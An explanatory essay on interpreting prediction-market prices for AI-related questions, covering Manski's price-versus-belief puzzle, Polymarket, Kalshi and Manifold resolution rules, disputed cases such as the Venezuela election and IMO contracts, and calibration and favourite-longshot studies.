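# How far to trust prediction markets on AI questions that are disputed or may never be settled

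## What a prediction market is and how its questions are settled

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The basic contract pays a fixed sum, usually 1 dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. The Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic project, have offered contracts on American elections since 1988. The big commercial exchanges date from 2020 and 2021, and they now also offer contracts on AI, such as whether a laboratory will release a model by a certain date, whether its chief executive will keep the job until New Year, or whether an AI system will cause an accident of a stated size.

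In each contract, a YES share pays 1 dollar if the event happens and a NO share pays 1 dollar if it doesn't, so the pair is always worth a dollar. Fees aside, if YES costs 30 cents, NO costs 70.

People read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance because a buyer would break even, on average, if the chance were 30%. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects an average of 40 cents back from a share that costs 30, and so has a reason to buy. Someone who puts it at 20% has a reason to buy NO. People who trade on poor estimates tend to lose money. In theory, these purchases move the price until it reflects the traders' combined information.

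### Why 30 cents need not mean 30%

That argument has a gap even when traders are honest and competent. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) assumes that traders care only about expected winnings, are too small to move the price, and have budgets unrelated to their opinions. Such a trader puts the whole budget on YES if their belief is above the price and on NO if it is below, regardless of the size of the difference. The exchange issues YES and NO shares in equal numbers, so under these assumptions the two sides balance only when the fraction of traders betting on YES equals the price.

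Suppose ten traders have 100 dollars each. Three think the event has a 90% chance of happening, and seven think it has a 25% chance. At a price of 30 cents, the three spend 300 dollars on 1,000 YES shares, the seven spend 700 dollars on 1,000 NO shares at 70 cents, and the market balances. The average belief is 44.5%. If the three instead thought the chance was 35% and the seven thought it was 2%, everyone would make the same trades at the same price, but the average belief would be 11.9%.

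Manski proved that a price *p* is consistent with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². For a price of 30 cents, that means anything from 9% to 51%. His example was a 2002 contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents, which is consistent with an average belief anywhere from 56% to 94%. The range is widest at 50 cents and narrows towards either end of the scale, but for rare events the top is a larger multiple of the bottom. At 5 cents, the range runs from 0.25% to 9.75%, a 39-fold difference.

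The result depends heavily on the assumption that traders bet everything they have. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, a reply to Manski, gives conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and finds that the two are usually close across a broad class of models. One sufficient condition is that traders with equal budgets bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, as cautious people might. In the first example above, the price would then rise from 30 cents to 44.5 cents. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* likewise finds that the price depends on how much traders dislike risk and how their opinions are spread, neither of which an observer can tell from the price. Manski also pointed out that if richer traders hold different opinions from poorer ones, the price weights opinions by money rather than counting each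 trader equally.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects more bluntly that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief. According to the post, defenders of these markets claim that the price predicts the event well, perhaps better than anything else, and Manski's proof doesn't contradict that claim. This seems right, and it matters for how people quote prices. Anyone with the market's track record can check whether events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time, but the price alone can't show that traders think there is a 30% chance.

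### Scoring prices against outcomes

A prediction market is calibrated if its prices match how often events happen, so that events priced at 20 cents happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is a property of many prices taken together. A single 20-cent contract that pays YES doesn't show whether the market is calibrated, because about one in five such contracts should pay YES.

The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades prices one at a time. Take the price as a probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result, and average over all the contracts. For three contracts:

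- 30 cents, and the event doesn't happen: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09
- 80 cents, and the event happens: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04
- 10 cents, and the event happens: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

The average is 0.31, where zero is perfect. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so these three prices did worse than that, entirely because of the third.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 210,608 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi and found that 38.1% of the resolved ones paid YES. Someone who had quoted 38 cents on every contract would have been almost perfectly calibrated across the set, with a Brier score of about 0.24, but the quotes would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

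Neither measure works without an outcome, so somebody has to declare one. A contract's resolution is the decision that it pays YES, pays NO or is void. The resolution criteria are the written rules and named sources used to make that decision, and the oracle is the person, committee or group of voters that makes it.

### The platforms

Prediction markets arrange trades in one of two ways. One is an order book, a list of standing offers in which buyers post the most they will pay and sellers post the least they will accept. A trade happens when a buyer's offer is at least as high as a seller's. Kalshi uses an order book, with prices from 1 to 99 cents. If few people post offers, the last price shown may come from an old trade between two people.

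An automated market maker is a program that will always trade, at a price it computes from the shares it holds. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe the rule used in the markets they studied on the platform Manifold. The program holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, charges *n*/(*n* + *y*) per YES share for a small purchase, and keeps the product of the two holdings constant after each trade. With 700 YES and 300 NO shares, the price is 30%. A trader who spends 100 units gets 275 YES shares and moves the price to 43%. If the program held ten times as many shares of each kind, spending the same 100 units would move the price only to about 31%. A jump in the price can therefore reflect important news, or one eager trader buying in a market where the program holds few shares.

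Four platforms matter for AI questions.

| Platform | What people stake | Who writes the questions | Who resolves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real money, held as crypto tokens | The company's Markets Team | Holders of a token called UMA, if there is a dispute; the Markets Team on the separate US site |
| Kalshi | US dollars | The company | The company, with a committee for hard cases |
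| Manifold | Mana, a play-money currency | Any user | Usually the user who wrote the question |
| Metaculus | Nothing, though some tournaments pay prizes | Staff and users, with review | Staff |

Polymarket handled about $7 billion of trades in 2024. It runs on a blockchain and lets traders stay pseudonymous. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi. Manifold hosts more separate questions than any other prediction market. Its users compete for places on leaderboards and, as Rasooly and Rozzi describe, for winnings they can give to charity. Most of Manifold is a play-money market, meaning that nobody can cash out their points, although it has also run markets in a currency redeemable for dollars.

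Metaculus often appears in the same charts as the other three, but it isn't a market because nobody trades on it. Forecasters submit probabilities, which the site pools into a community forecast, essentially a median that gives recent entries more weight. Manski's puzzle doesn't arise there in the same form, because the pooled number is a summary of stated beliefs. But careless forecasters lose only points, not money.

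### How Polymarket resolves a contract

Polymarket has the most elaborate procedure of the four. Its Markets Team first writes a title and a set of rules covering the source, the end date and edge cases. The rules, not the title, determine the payout, as Polymarket stresses to traders. The next steps on the international site are as follows.

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, typically 750 dollars, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or too early. Polymarket's general instructions are that anyone can do this, but on most markets that no longer holds. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, part of an online handbook to the site, restricts most proposals to approved accounts. To qualify, under the criteria in UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an account needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%.
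2. For two hours anyone can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the contract pays out. This is how the ordinary case ends.
3. After a first dispute, a second proposal starts a new round. If somebody disputes that one as well, the question goes to the holders of UMA tokens, who get 24 to 48 hours to read evidence and argue on the chat service Discord.
4. The token-holders vote. They have 24 hours to submit a hidden vote and another 24 hours to reveal it, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens that the voter has staked, meaning locked up as a deposit.
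5. An answer wins if it gets at least 5 million tokens and clears a 65% threshold. UMA's *DVM 2.0* measures the 65% against all staked tokens, while Polymarket Guide's *Becoming a Voter* measures it against the votes. If no answer gets there, the vote rolls over to the next round, up to four times.

Settling a disputed contract takes four to six days in total. The whitelist has made disputes rarer. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that disputes fell by 68% and incorrect proposals by 59% in the first month after enforcement began in September 2025. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that a contract about the bitcoin wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unknown inventor, still went to final review in December 2026 after two YES proposals were challenged.

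Polymarket Guide's *Voting* lists four main answers that voters can choose: No, Yes, Unknown and Early Proposal. "Early Proposal" leaves the contract open. "Unknown" pays 50 cents on every share, so a trader who bought YES at 10 cents makes 40 cents a share even though nobody has established that the event happened.

A voter who backs a losing answer, or doesn't vote, forfeits 0.1% of their stake to those who backed the winning answer, whether or not that answer is true. The designers rely on a Schelling point, an answer people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. The truth is the obvious choice when the facts are clear, but when they aren't, a voter does best by guessing how the other large holders will vote, and some of those holders may have bet on the contract.

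Polymarket can also publish a clarification after trading has begun, which may not change the question's fundamental intent. Voters should take it into account.

### How Kalshi and Manifold resolve theirs

Kalshi's procedure is shorter. Each contract's terms name the rules and the source. After the contract expires, Kalshi's staff check the source and decide the outcome, which takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Disputed outcomes can go to an Outcome Review Committee drawn from the company's board. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* points out that there is no independent appeal. If Kalshi judges an outcome impossible to resolve, it can settle the contract at the last traded price, so a share that last traded at 30 cents pays 30 cents regardless of what happened.

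In March 2026 Kalshi moved to add a similar provision to its rulebook for contracts whose main subject dies, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. The provision could plausibly cover a contract on how long a named executive will stay at an AI laboratory.

Most Kalshi contracts end with a clear result. In Le's data, which run to the end of 2025, 98.6% of contracts past their closing date had a definite YES or NO. The figure for politics was lower, at 94.1%. Le sorted the contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, with no category for AI, and the overall figure comes mostly from contracts on sports and prices.

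On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it, but moderators can step in if that person disappears or resolves it incorrectly. A question can resolve to YES, NO or a percentage in between, or it can be cancelled, which undoes the trades. Traders are therefore betting partly on one stranger's judgement, though they can look at that person's past questions.

### Four kinds of AI question

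These procedures all assume that the oracle can find out what happened. For AI questions that is sometimes true.

The question "Will a named laboratory release a new model to the public by 30 June?" is *settled by public fact*, because anyone can check the answer on 1 July. The process described above works about as well for this question as it does for a football result.

Whether a thief will copy the weights of a leading laboratory's best model this year is a question *settled only if someone discloses* the theft. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them has the model.) The laboratory might know about a theft by March and keep quiet. If nobody discloses it by the end of the year, a contract with a year-end deadline will normally pay NO, even though the theft happened.

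Some questions are *settled by judgement*. One example is whether any company will have built artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental work, by the end of 2030. Even if every relevant fact were public, traders could still disagree about whether a system qualifies. Such questions also arise outside AI. In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (2026) reported on a contract held up over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace.

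Nobody will ever observe whether a model that a laboratory withheld would have caused a disaster if released, so that question is *never settled*. An exchange could still list it, but would have to end the contract some other way, such as by paying 50 cents a share, paying the last traded price or following a panel's opinion. The contract might also never end. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the software that connects Polymarket's newer contracts to UMA, notes that nothing in the code limits how long a market can stay unresolved, although Polymarket's administrators can close one by a separate route.

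Rewording a contract can change what is needed to settle it. Settling "Will a thief copy the weights?" depends on someone disclosing the theft. "Will the laboratory announce by 31 December that a thief has copied the weights?" is much easier to settle because an announcement is public. But the two questions can have different answers. If a thief copies the weights in March and the laboratory says nothing, the true answer to the first question is YES, while the second contract should resolve NO.

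## Working out what the contract pays on

A contract's price roughly reflects the chance that the oracle will resolve it YES. That can be far from the chance of the event a reader cares about, as with the contract on whether a laboratory will announce a theft of its weights.

### From the price to the event

Call the event the reader cares about E. The contract can resolve YES after E happens, or it can resolve YES although E never happened. The two chances add up:

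P(YES) = P(E) × P(YES given E) + P(not E) × P(YES given not E)

Because P(not E) is 1 − P(E), this rearranges to

P(E) = [P(YES) − P(YES given not E)] ÷ [P(YES given E) − P(YES given not E)]

If the announcement contract trades at 12 cents, we can read that as a 12% chance of YES. If the weights are stolen, there is perhaps a 40% chance that the laboratory notices and announces it in time. If they aren't, there might still be a 2% chance of YES, for example because the laboratory mistakenly announces a theft. The chance of a theft, P(E), is then (0.12 − 0.02) ÷ (0.40 − 0.02), or about 0.26, more than double the 12% implied by the price.

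The 40% and the 2% are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. This table gives the implied chance of a theft for other guesses at the same 12-cent price.

| Chance of YES without a theft | 20% chance of YES after a theft | 40% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% | 13% |
| 2% | 56% | 26% | 11% |
| 5% | 47% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 7% | 2.5% |

The price has to lie between the chance of YES after a theft and the chance of YES without one. If those guesses are 10% and 2%, the formula gives a 125% chance of a theft, so either a guess or the price must be wrong. The closer together the two guesses are, the more the formula magnifies small errors in the price. With the original guesses, a price that is one cent too high raises the estimated chance of a theft by 2.6 percentage points. If the guess for YES after a theft were 20% instead of 40%, the same error would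 raise it by 5.6 points.

The estimate also depends on whose guesses go into the calculation. If the traders think the laboratory would announce 90% of thefts, a price of 12 cents means they put the chance of a theft at 11%. A reader who assumes 40% instead and reports the result, 26%, as the market's estimate is attributing to the traders a view they don't hold. The comments under a contract sometimes show what traders are assuming.

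When a contract can end in something other than YES or NO, expected payouts replace the conditional chances. If there is a 40% chance of YES after a theft and a 10% chance of an "Unknown" resolution that pays 50 cents, the expected payout is 0.40 + (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.45.

The same arithmetic applies after the contract has ended. In the original example, a NO resolution lowers the chance that a theft happened only from 26% to 18%, because most thefts would have ended in NO too.

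Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* that when resolution is unreliable, prices mix the probability of the outcome with traders' beliefs about how the oracle will rule. A reader can use the formula to separate the two only as well as they can guess those beliefs.

### "Which company has the best AI model?"

Polymarket regularly lists a contract on which company has the best AI model. The version for the end of 2025 drew $31.1 million in trades, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*. The June 2026 version drew $5 million from 7,380 traders. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* reproduces the June contract's rules, which concern a leaderboard.

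The leaderboard is Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into scores. The contract pays on the company that owns the top-ranked model, so only each company's highest-ranked model matters. A model that isn't on the leaderboard can't win, however capable it is.

The contract uses only the text leaderboard, with "style control" off. Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes regardless of content. Polymarket also ran a smaller contract with the adjustment on, which drew $1 million from 1,747 traders, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June style control on*. Although both contracts used the same leaderboard at the same moment, they could have paid on different companies.

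That moment was noon, New York time, on 30 June. A bet on a model that led all month but lost first place at eleven that morning would have paid nothing, as would a bet on a better model released that afternoon.

If models tie on rank, the Arena score decides, using the unrounded values in the site's data if necessary. If they still tie, the company that comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* instead ranks models by score and breaks any tie alphabetically. If the site showed 1,500 for both companies, but the unrounded scores were 1,499.8 for Google and 1,500.3 for xAI, xAI would win under the first version, while Google would win under Accrue's if the oracle used the displayed scores.

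If the leaderboard is offline at noon, resolution is delayed until it comes back online. If it never does, the contract resolves on "another resolution source", which the rules don't name.

The price is therefore a forecast of which company's public chatbot the site's voters will like best at a particular hour. Their votes partly reflect general ability, but laboratories can tune models for the leaderboard, and the votes don't directly test whether a model can finish a week of programming or get its facts right. Suppose a reader wants to know which company has the best model for scientific research, and guesses that this company has a 50% chance of topping the Arena while any other given company has a 20% chance. A price of 30 cents for a company then implies a 33% chance that it is the best at research. If the reader's second guess were 25% instead of 20%, which nobody could rule out, the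 answer would drop to 20%.

### Three contracts that went wrong

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024. Polymarket's rules for its contract on the winner gave "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source and also mentioned a consensus of credible reporting. Nicolás Maduro's government declared him re-elected. The opposition published figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won, and international observers alleged fraud. The two sources in the rules pointed to different winners.

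*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trading on a contract about Venezuela's presidential election. Maduro traded at 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August. On 6 August, with $6.15 million bet, the contract resolved to González. Venezuelans had already voted, so these price changes largely reflected guesses about the ruling. At one point Maduro's price fell to 63%, probably because the US government, which is not an official Venezuelan source, had said it thought González won.

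The post's author would have resolved the contract to Maduro because of the word "primary", and one commenter thought the wording was perfectly clear. The author replied that even official Venezuelan bodies can disagree, as they had after the 2018 election. Manifold avoided the problem by paying on whoever the national electoral council declared the winner, which was Maduro, and Metaculus also resolved its question to him. Polymarket paid González's backers a dollar a share, though Maduro remained president until American forces captured him in January 2026.

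In February 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket reached different outcomes on contracts about who would perform at the Super Bowl. Traders had put $47.3 million into Kalshi's market and over $10 million into Polymarket's, according to the law firm Steptoe. The rapper Cardi B appeared during Bad Bunny's half-time show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket resolved its contract YES. Kalshi's rulebook excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, but it wasn't clear whether she had sung. Kalshi froze trading and settled at the last price, 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. One YES trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and asked for about $3,700, and the regulator responded that exchanges write their own rules.

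Someone who had bought YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket, thinking that one of the two had to pay a dollar, would have received 26 cents for the pair. The opposite pair paid $1.74.

Contracts with similar titles often have differences like this. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, give the example of contracts on New York's highest temperature, which Kalshi resolves with readings from Central Park and Polymarket with readings from LaGuardia Airport. A history of identical resolutions doesn't prove that two contracts are the same, because, as *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) points out, their rules may differ over situations that haven't come up yet.

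The AI case concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that in July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Polymarket had a contract on whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of the year, with $1 million traded. YES cost a tenth of a cent in the last trades listed by Polymarket Explorer's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*.

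The rules named two outside competitions as the source, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. The contract would resolve YES if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize, but Google and OpenAI had announced their results themselves. The source clause is the most likely reason for the near-zero price, since the opening sentence of the rules, read alone, supported YES.

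Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had no such clause. Before the contest, a commenter noticed that Manifold's price was about 70%, against 30% on real-money markets, and another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. If so, traders on both sides could have agreed on a 70% chance of a gold-medal score, while the real-money traders saw a 43% chance that such a score would satisfy their rules (0.70 × 0.43 = 0.30). The price gap may therefore have reflected the different rules rather than any disagreement about AI's mathematical ability. A third contract, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, resolved NO on 29 July.

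Polymarket reused its source clause the following year. In June 2026, Polymarket Explorer's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* showed YES at 82 cents, with only $6,000 traded. Those traders may have expected one of the two competitions to confirm a win, or they may not have looked at what happened to the last contract.

### Is one bad resolution in twenty tolerable?

A commenter on the LessWrong post about Venezuela argued that it would be fine if about 5% of markets ended in dispute, because traders can allow for the risk. Someone with money in 10,000 contracts might see 500 resolve strangely, but would gain about as often as they lost. The main drawback would be a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

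The author answered with a thought experiment about a security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive Sundar Pichai's head. The commenter thought people could trade this perfectly well. Another participant agreed that traders would settle on a price, but asked what anyone could learn from a 10% fall, since it could reflect either bad news about Google or Pichai losing hair.

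The author also argued that ambiguity is most likely in controversial cases, where a trusted answer would be most useful, and that it discourages people from making the trades that would close price gaps between platforms. Gebele and Matthes found that such gaps persist, typically at 2–4% after trading costs, even between the most heavily traded equivalent contracts. They attributed the gaps mainly to the need to tie up money on both platforms until resolution. Because gaps of this size are common, readers can infer little from a three-point difference between Kalshi and Polymarket.

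Measured dispute rates are well below 5%. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed outcomes on Polymarket up to the end of November 2025, or 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives about 1.5% for UMA's oracle. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events, or 0.4%, although the disputed events had attracted $972 million of trades. These rates don't measure ambiguity directly, because people can dispute a proposal simply for coming too early, and a badly worded contract can pay out without a challenge.

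In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander argues that a few contracts are bound to go wrong, because Polymarket resolves about a thousand a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, and no set of rules can cover every possible state of the world. He judged all but one of the recent controversies he reviewed to be honest cases of ambiguous rules. Wen and colleagues offer some support for this view. They gave 259 disputed contracts to language models with web search, and the best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final ruling in 232. So it seems an outsider could have reached the final ruling in most disputes, though the researchers relied on instructions to stop the models from using information published after the ruling.

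AI questions may be much more ambiguous than average. In 2024, another commenter under the LessWrong post guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus, and two thirds of those on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to shift the commenter's own estimate by more than 10%. This is only one person's guess. Questions about benchmarks, for example, often left out whether a model could search the web or take the majority answer from many attempts.

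The tolerant argument works for a trader with thousands of contracts, but less well for a reader looking at one price, particularly a low one. Suppose that 5% of contracts resolve by coin toss, whatever happened. A contract on an event with a 50% chance would still trade at 50 cents, but one on an event with a 2% chance would trade at 4.4 cents, and more than half of that price would come from the coin toss. Contracts on AI disasters tend to have low prices.

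### Clauses to look for

Reading the rules won't reliably show which contracts will end in dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed contracts, and the best model classified 57% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports. The rules can still help you guess the two conditional chances in the formula, and the clauses below affect those chances most.

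- The definition of the event. Polymarket's contract on an American invasion of Venezuela required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". It resolved NO after American forces bombed the country and seized its president.
- What counts as a release. Polymarket's rules for xAI's model Grok 5, which ClearMarket reproduces, accept an open beta or an open waiting list but no closed beta. A contract on the launch of Polymarket's own US site ran into trouble over this point. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders couldn't agree whether opening the site to a small group of testers made it "live".
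- Names and labels. The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model* exclude version names that appear on the company's website by mistake, or that don't match a model the public can use.
- The source, and which source wins if two of them disagree.
- Whether the event or the source sets the date. Hall describes a contract on the end of a US government shutdown that paid according to a government website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, the website changed on the 13th, and traders who had picked the 12th lost.
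- Evidence that arrives after the deadline. The company Strategy sold bitcoin in the last days of May 2026 and disclosed it on 1 June. A contract on a sale by 31 May then traded at 12 cents, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May Bitcoin sale* (2026).
- Corrections. Kalshi resolved a contract on the Oscars' television audience using the first figure in the *New York Times*, and kept to it when the paper published a higher one the next day.
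- A missing source. The xAI contract resolves NO if the leaderboard stays unavailable through the seventh day after a release, even though the release happened.
- What the contract pays if nobody can tell, and who decides that. Steptoe advises exchanges to limit their own discretion here and to test the rules against odd cases, such as partial participation, before trading opens.
- Clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official ones, affecting 1,350 Polymarket questions, and most came before anyone had proposed an outcome. They can also come very late. Polymarket Guide describes one, issued an hour before voting began, that allowed evidence published after the deadline. Anyone quoting a price should reread the rules that day.

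## What past accuracy shows, and which questions it leaves out

After reading the rules, a reader can check how often contracts at the same price and on the same kind of subject have paid YES. Le examined 353 million trades up to the end of 2025, on about 429,000 contracts split almost evenly between Kalshi and Polymarket. Le found that contracts at the same price have paid YES at quite different rates depending on the subject and on the horizon, the time between a trade and the end of the contract.

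### The same price on different subjects

Le kept trades at prices from 5 to 95 cents and sorted them by subject, horizon and size. For each group, Le fitted a curve relating price to how often contracts paid YES. The main result is the curve's slope. A slope of 1 means prices match frequencies, provided the contracts don't lean towards YES or NO overall. If the slope is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so 70-cent events happen more than 70% of the time and 30-cent events less than 30%. If it is below 1, prices are too extreme.

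These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before closing | 1 week to 1 month | More than 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon. Sports prices were about right in the last two days but much too close to 50% more than a month ahead. Most subjects show some of this pull toward 50% at longer horizons, partly because traders want compensation for waiting to be paid. Entertainment is the exception, with a calibration slope of 0.96 beyond a month, where 1 is perfect calibration.

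Le also ran a check that assumed only that events with higher prices happen more often. In that check, events priced at 75 cents happened an estimated 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather.

### The recalibration formula

Recalibration means adjusting a price by the errors that similar prices showed in the past. Le's formula does this with odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *p* is the price in dollars and *q* is the corrected probability, then

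q ÷ (1 − q) = eᵃ × [p ÷ (1 − p)]ᵇ

Here *b* is the slope, *e* is about 2.718, and *a* is an intercept that shifts every price in the group towards YES or NO. When *a* is zero, eᵃ is 1 and has no effect.

Le's example is a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closes. The odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives corrected odds of 4.71. The corrected probability is 4.71 ÷ 5.71, or 0.825, which Le rounds to 83%.

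The choice of slope matters a great deal, as these results with a zero intercept show:

| Price | Slope 0.96 (entertainment, over a month) | Slope 1.74 (sports, over a month) | Slope 1.83 (politics, a week to a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10.8% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 30 cents | 30.7% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| 70 cents | 69.3% | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| 90 cents | 89.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% |

Suppose a contract on an AI laboratory trades at 10 cents with three months to run. Adjusting the price with the entertainment slope barely changes it, while the sports slope cuts it to about 2 cents. There is no obvious reason to prefer either slope, because Le's data has no separate category for technology. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into "Other", along with celebrity events and internet memes. This category holds 42.5% of the contracts, and Le leaves it out of the comparison between platforms.

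Averaging the six subjects doesn't solve the problem either, because AI isn't one of them. Le's model did fairly well at describing the groups it was fitted to, but it did poorly when Le left out a whole subject and predicted it from the other five.

### How solid is the 83%?

Even for politics, the 83% is uncertain. The intercept for political contracts averaged about zero, but in individual groups it was typically 0.2 above or below zero. An intercept of 0.2 puts the 70-cent contract at 85%, and an intercept of −0.2 puts it at 79%.

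Weighting makes a larger difference. Le's slopes weight each trade by its number of shares, so a 1,000-share trade counts a thousand times as much as a one-share trade. Le reports that counting each trade once lowers the political slope by 0.54 for trades between two days and a week before closing. That leaves a slope of about 1.29, at which a price of 70 cents would imply a 75% probability.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025, using at most one price per contract per day from the last ten days of trading. For each subject, they fitted a straight line to estimate a contract's chance of paying out from its price. The line for politics gives a 70-cent contract a chance of just under 70%, almost the same as its price implies.

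The samples cover different periods and horizons, so the results needn't match exactly. But a 13-point gap suggests that much of Le's correction comes from a few heavily traded contracts, probably including those on the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who wants to know about a typical contract should give these heavily traded ones less weight than Le does.

The slope also differs by platform. More than a month before closing, Le's slope for political markets is 1.73 on Kalshi but 1.08 on Polymarket. At those slopes, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 81% on Kalshi and 71% on Polymarket.

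Le estimates that about half the variation in slopes between groups is noise. This is partly because trades aren't independent. Thousands of people may trade the same contract, and all those trades turn out right or wrong together.

A correction based on old contracts may not improve the prices of new ones. Qiu and Qiu (2026) tested one in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, using daily temperature contracts for ten cities. They fitted a flexible curve to contracts from December to May and applied it to those from July. The scores improved by so little that chance could explain the difference. The test didn't cover AI questions, but weather is a favourable case for recalibration because near-identical contracts resolve every day.

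### Cheap contracts usually cost too much

Favourite-longshot bias is the tendency of markets to overprice unlikely outcomes and underprice likely ones. A slope above 1 is one form of it. The bias matters here because many contracts on AI accidents and sudden dismissals trade at low prices.

Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit before fees. At low prices, a small error in the probability can cause a large loss. If a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, its price is off by two percentage points, and its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. The researchers found some evidence that this bias was weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024.

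The Polymarket evidence is larger but harder to summarise. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. If held until resolution, shares bought below 10 cents would have lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and shares bought at 90 cents or more would have gained 0.8 cents per dollar.

The 95% confidence interval for the return on cheap shares runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain, so the true loss could be zero. The result also depends on how the contracts are averaged. Cheap shares lose 6.3% if each contract counts equally, but gain 4.1% if each of Polymarket's groups of related contracts counts equally.

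The difference arises because groups with many contracts tend to have worse returns on cheap shares. Polymarket's question about which company has the best AI model is such a group, with a separate contract for each company, most of them cheap. The comparison therefore gives some reason to distrust the prices of the cheap contracts in that group.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, unlike Le, report technology separately. They use Polymarket's "Tech" label, which covers 3,656 resolved contracts and is probably the closest available category for AI contracts. When each contract counted equally, shares below 10 cents lost 20.7%, with an interval from 5.6% to 35.7%. Shares at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. When contracts were weighted by money, shares below 10 cents lost a similar 18.9%, but the interval includes zero.

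The tables don't support a correction as precise as lowering a 5-cent technology contract to a 4% chance, because the average return can be negative even when contracts pay out more often than their prices imply. Suppose one kind of contract costs 1 cent and pays out 0.5% of the time, while another costs 9 cents and pays out 10% of the time. Buyers lose 50% on the first and gain 11% on the second, an average loss of about 19%. Yet the contracts pay out more often than their prices imply, by a quarter of a percentage point on average.

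Polymarket as a whole showed a similar pattern. When each contract counted equally, cheap shares lost money on average, although they paid out slightly more often than their prices implied. This can happen because the same pricing error changes the percentage return more when a share is cheaper. So the evidence favours estimating a probability somewhat below the price of a cheap technology contract, but it doesn't show how far below at any particular price.

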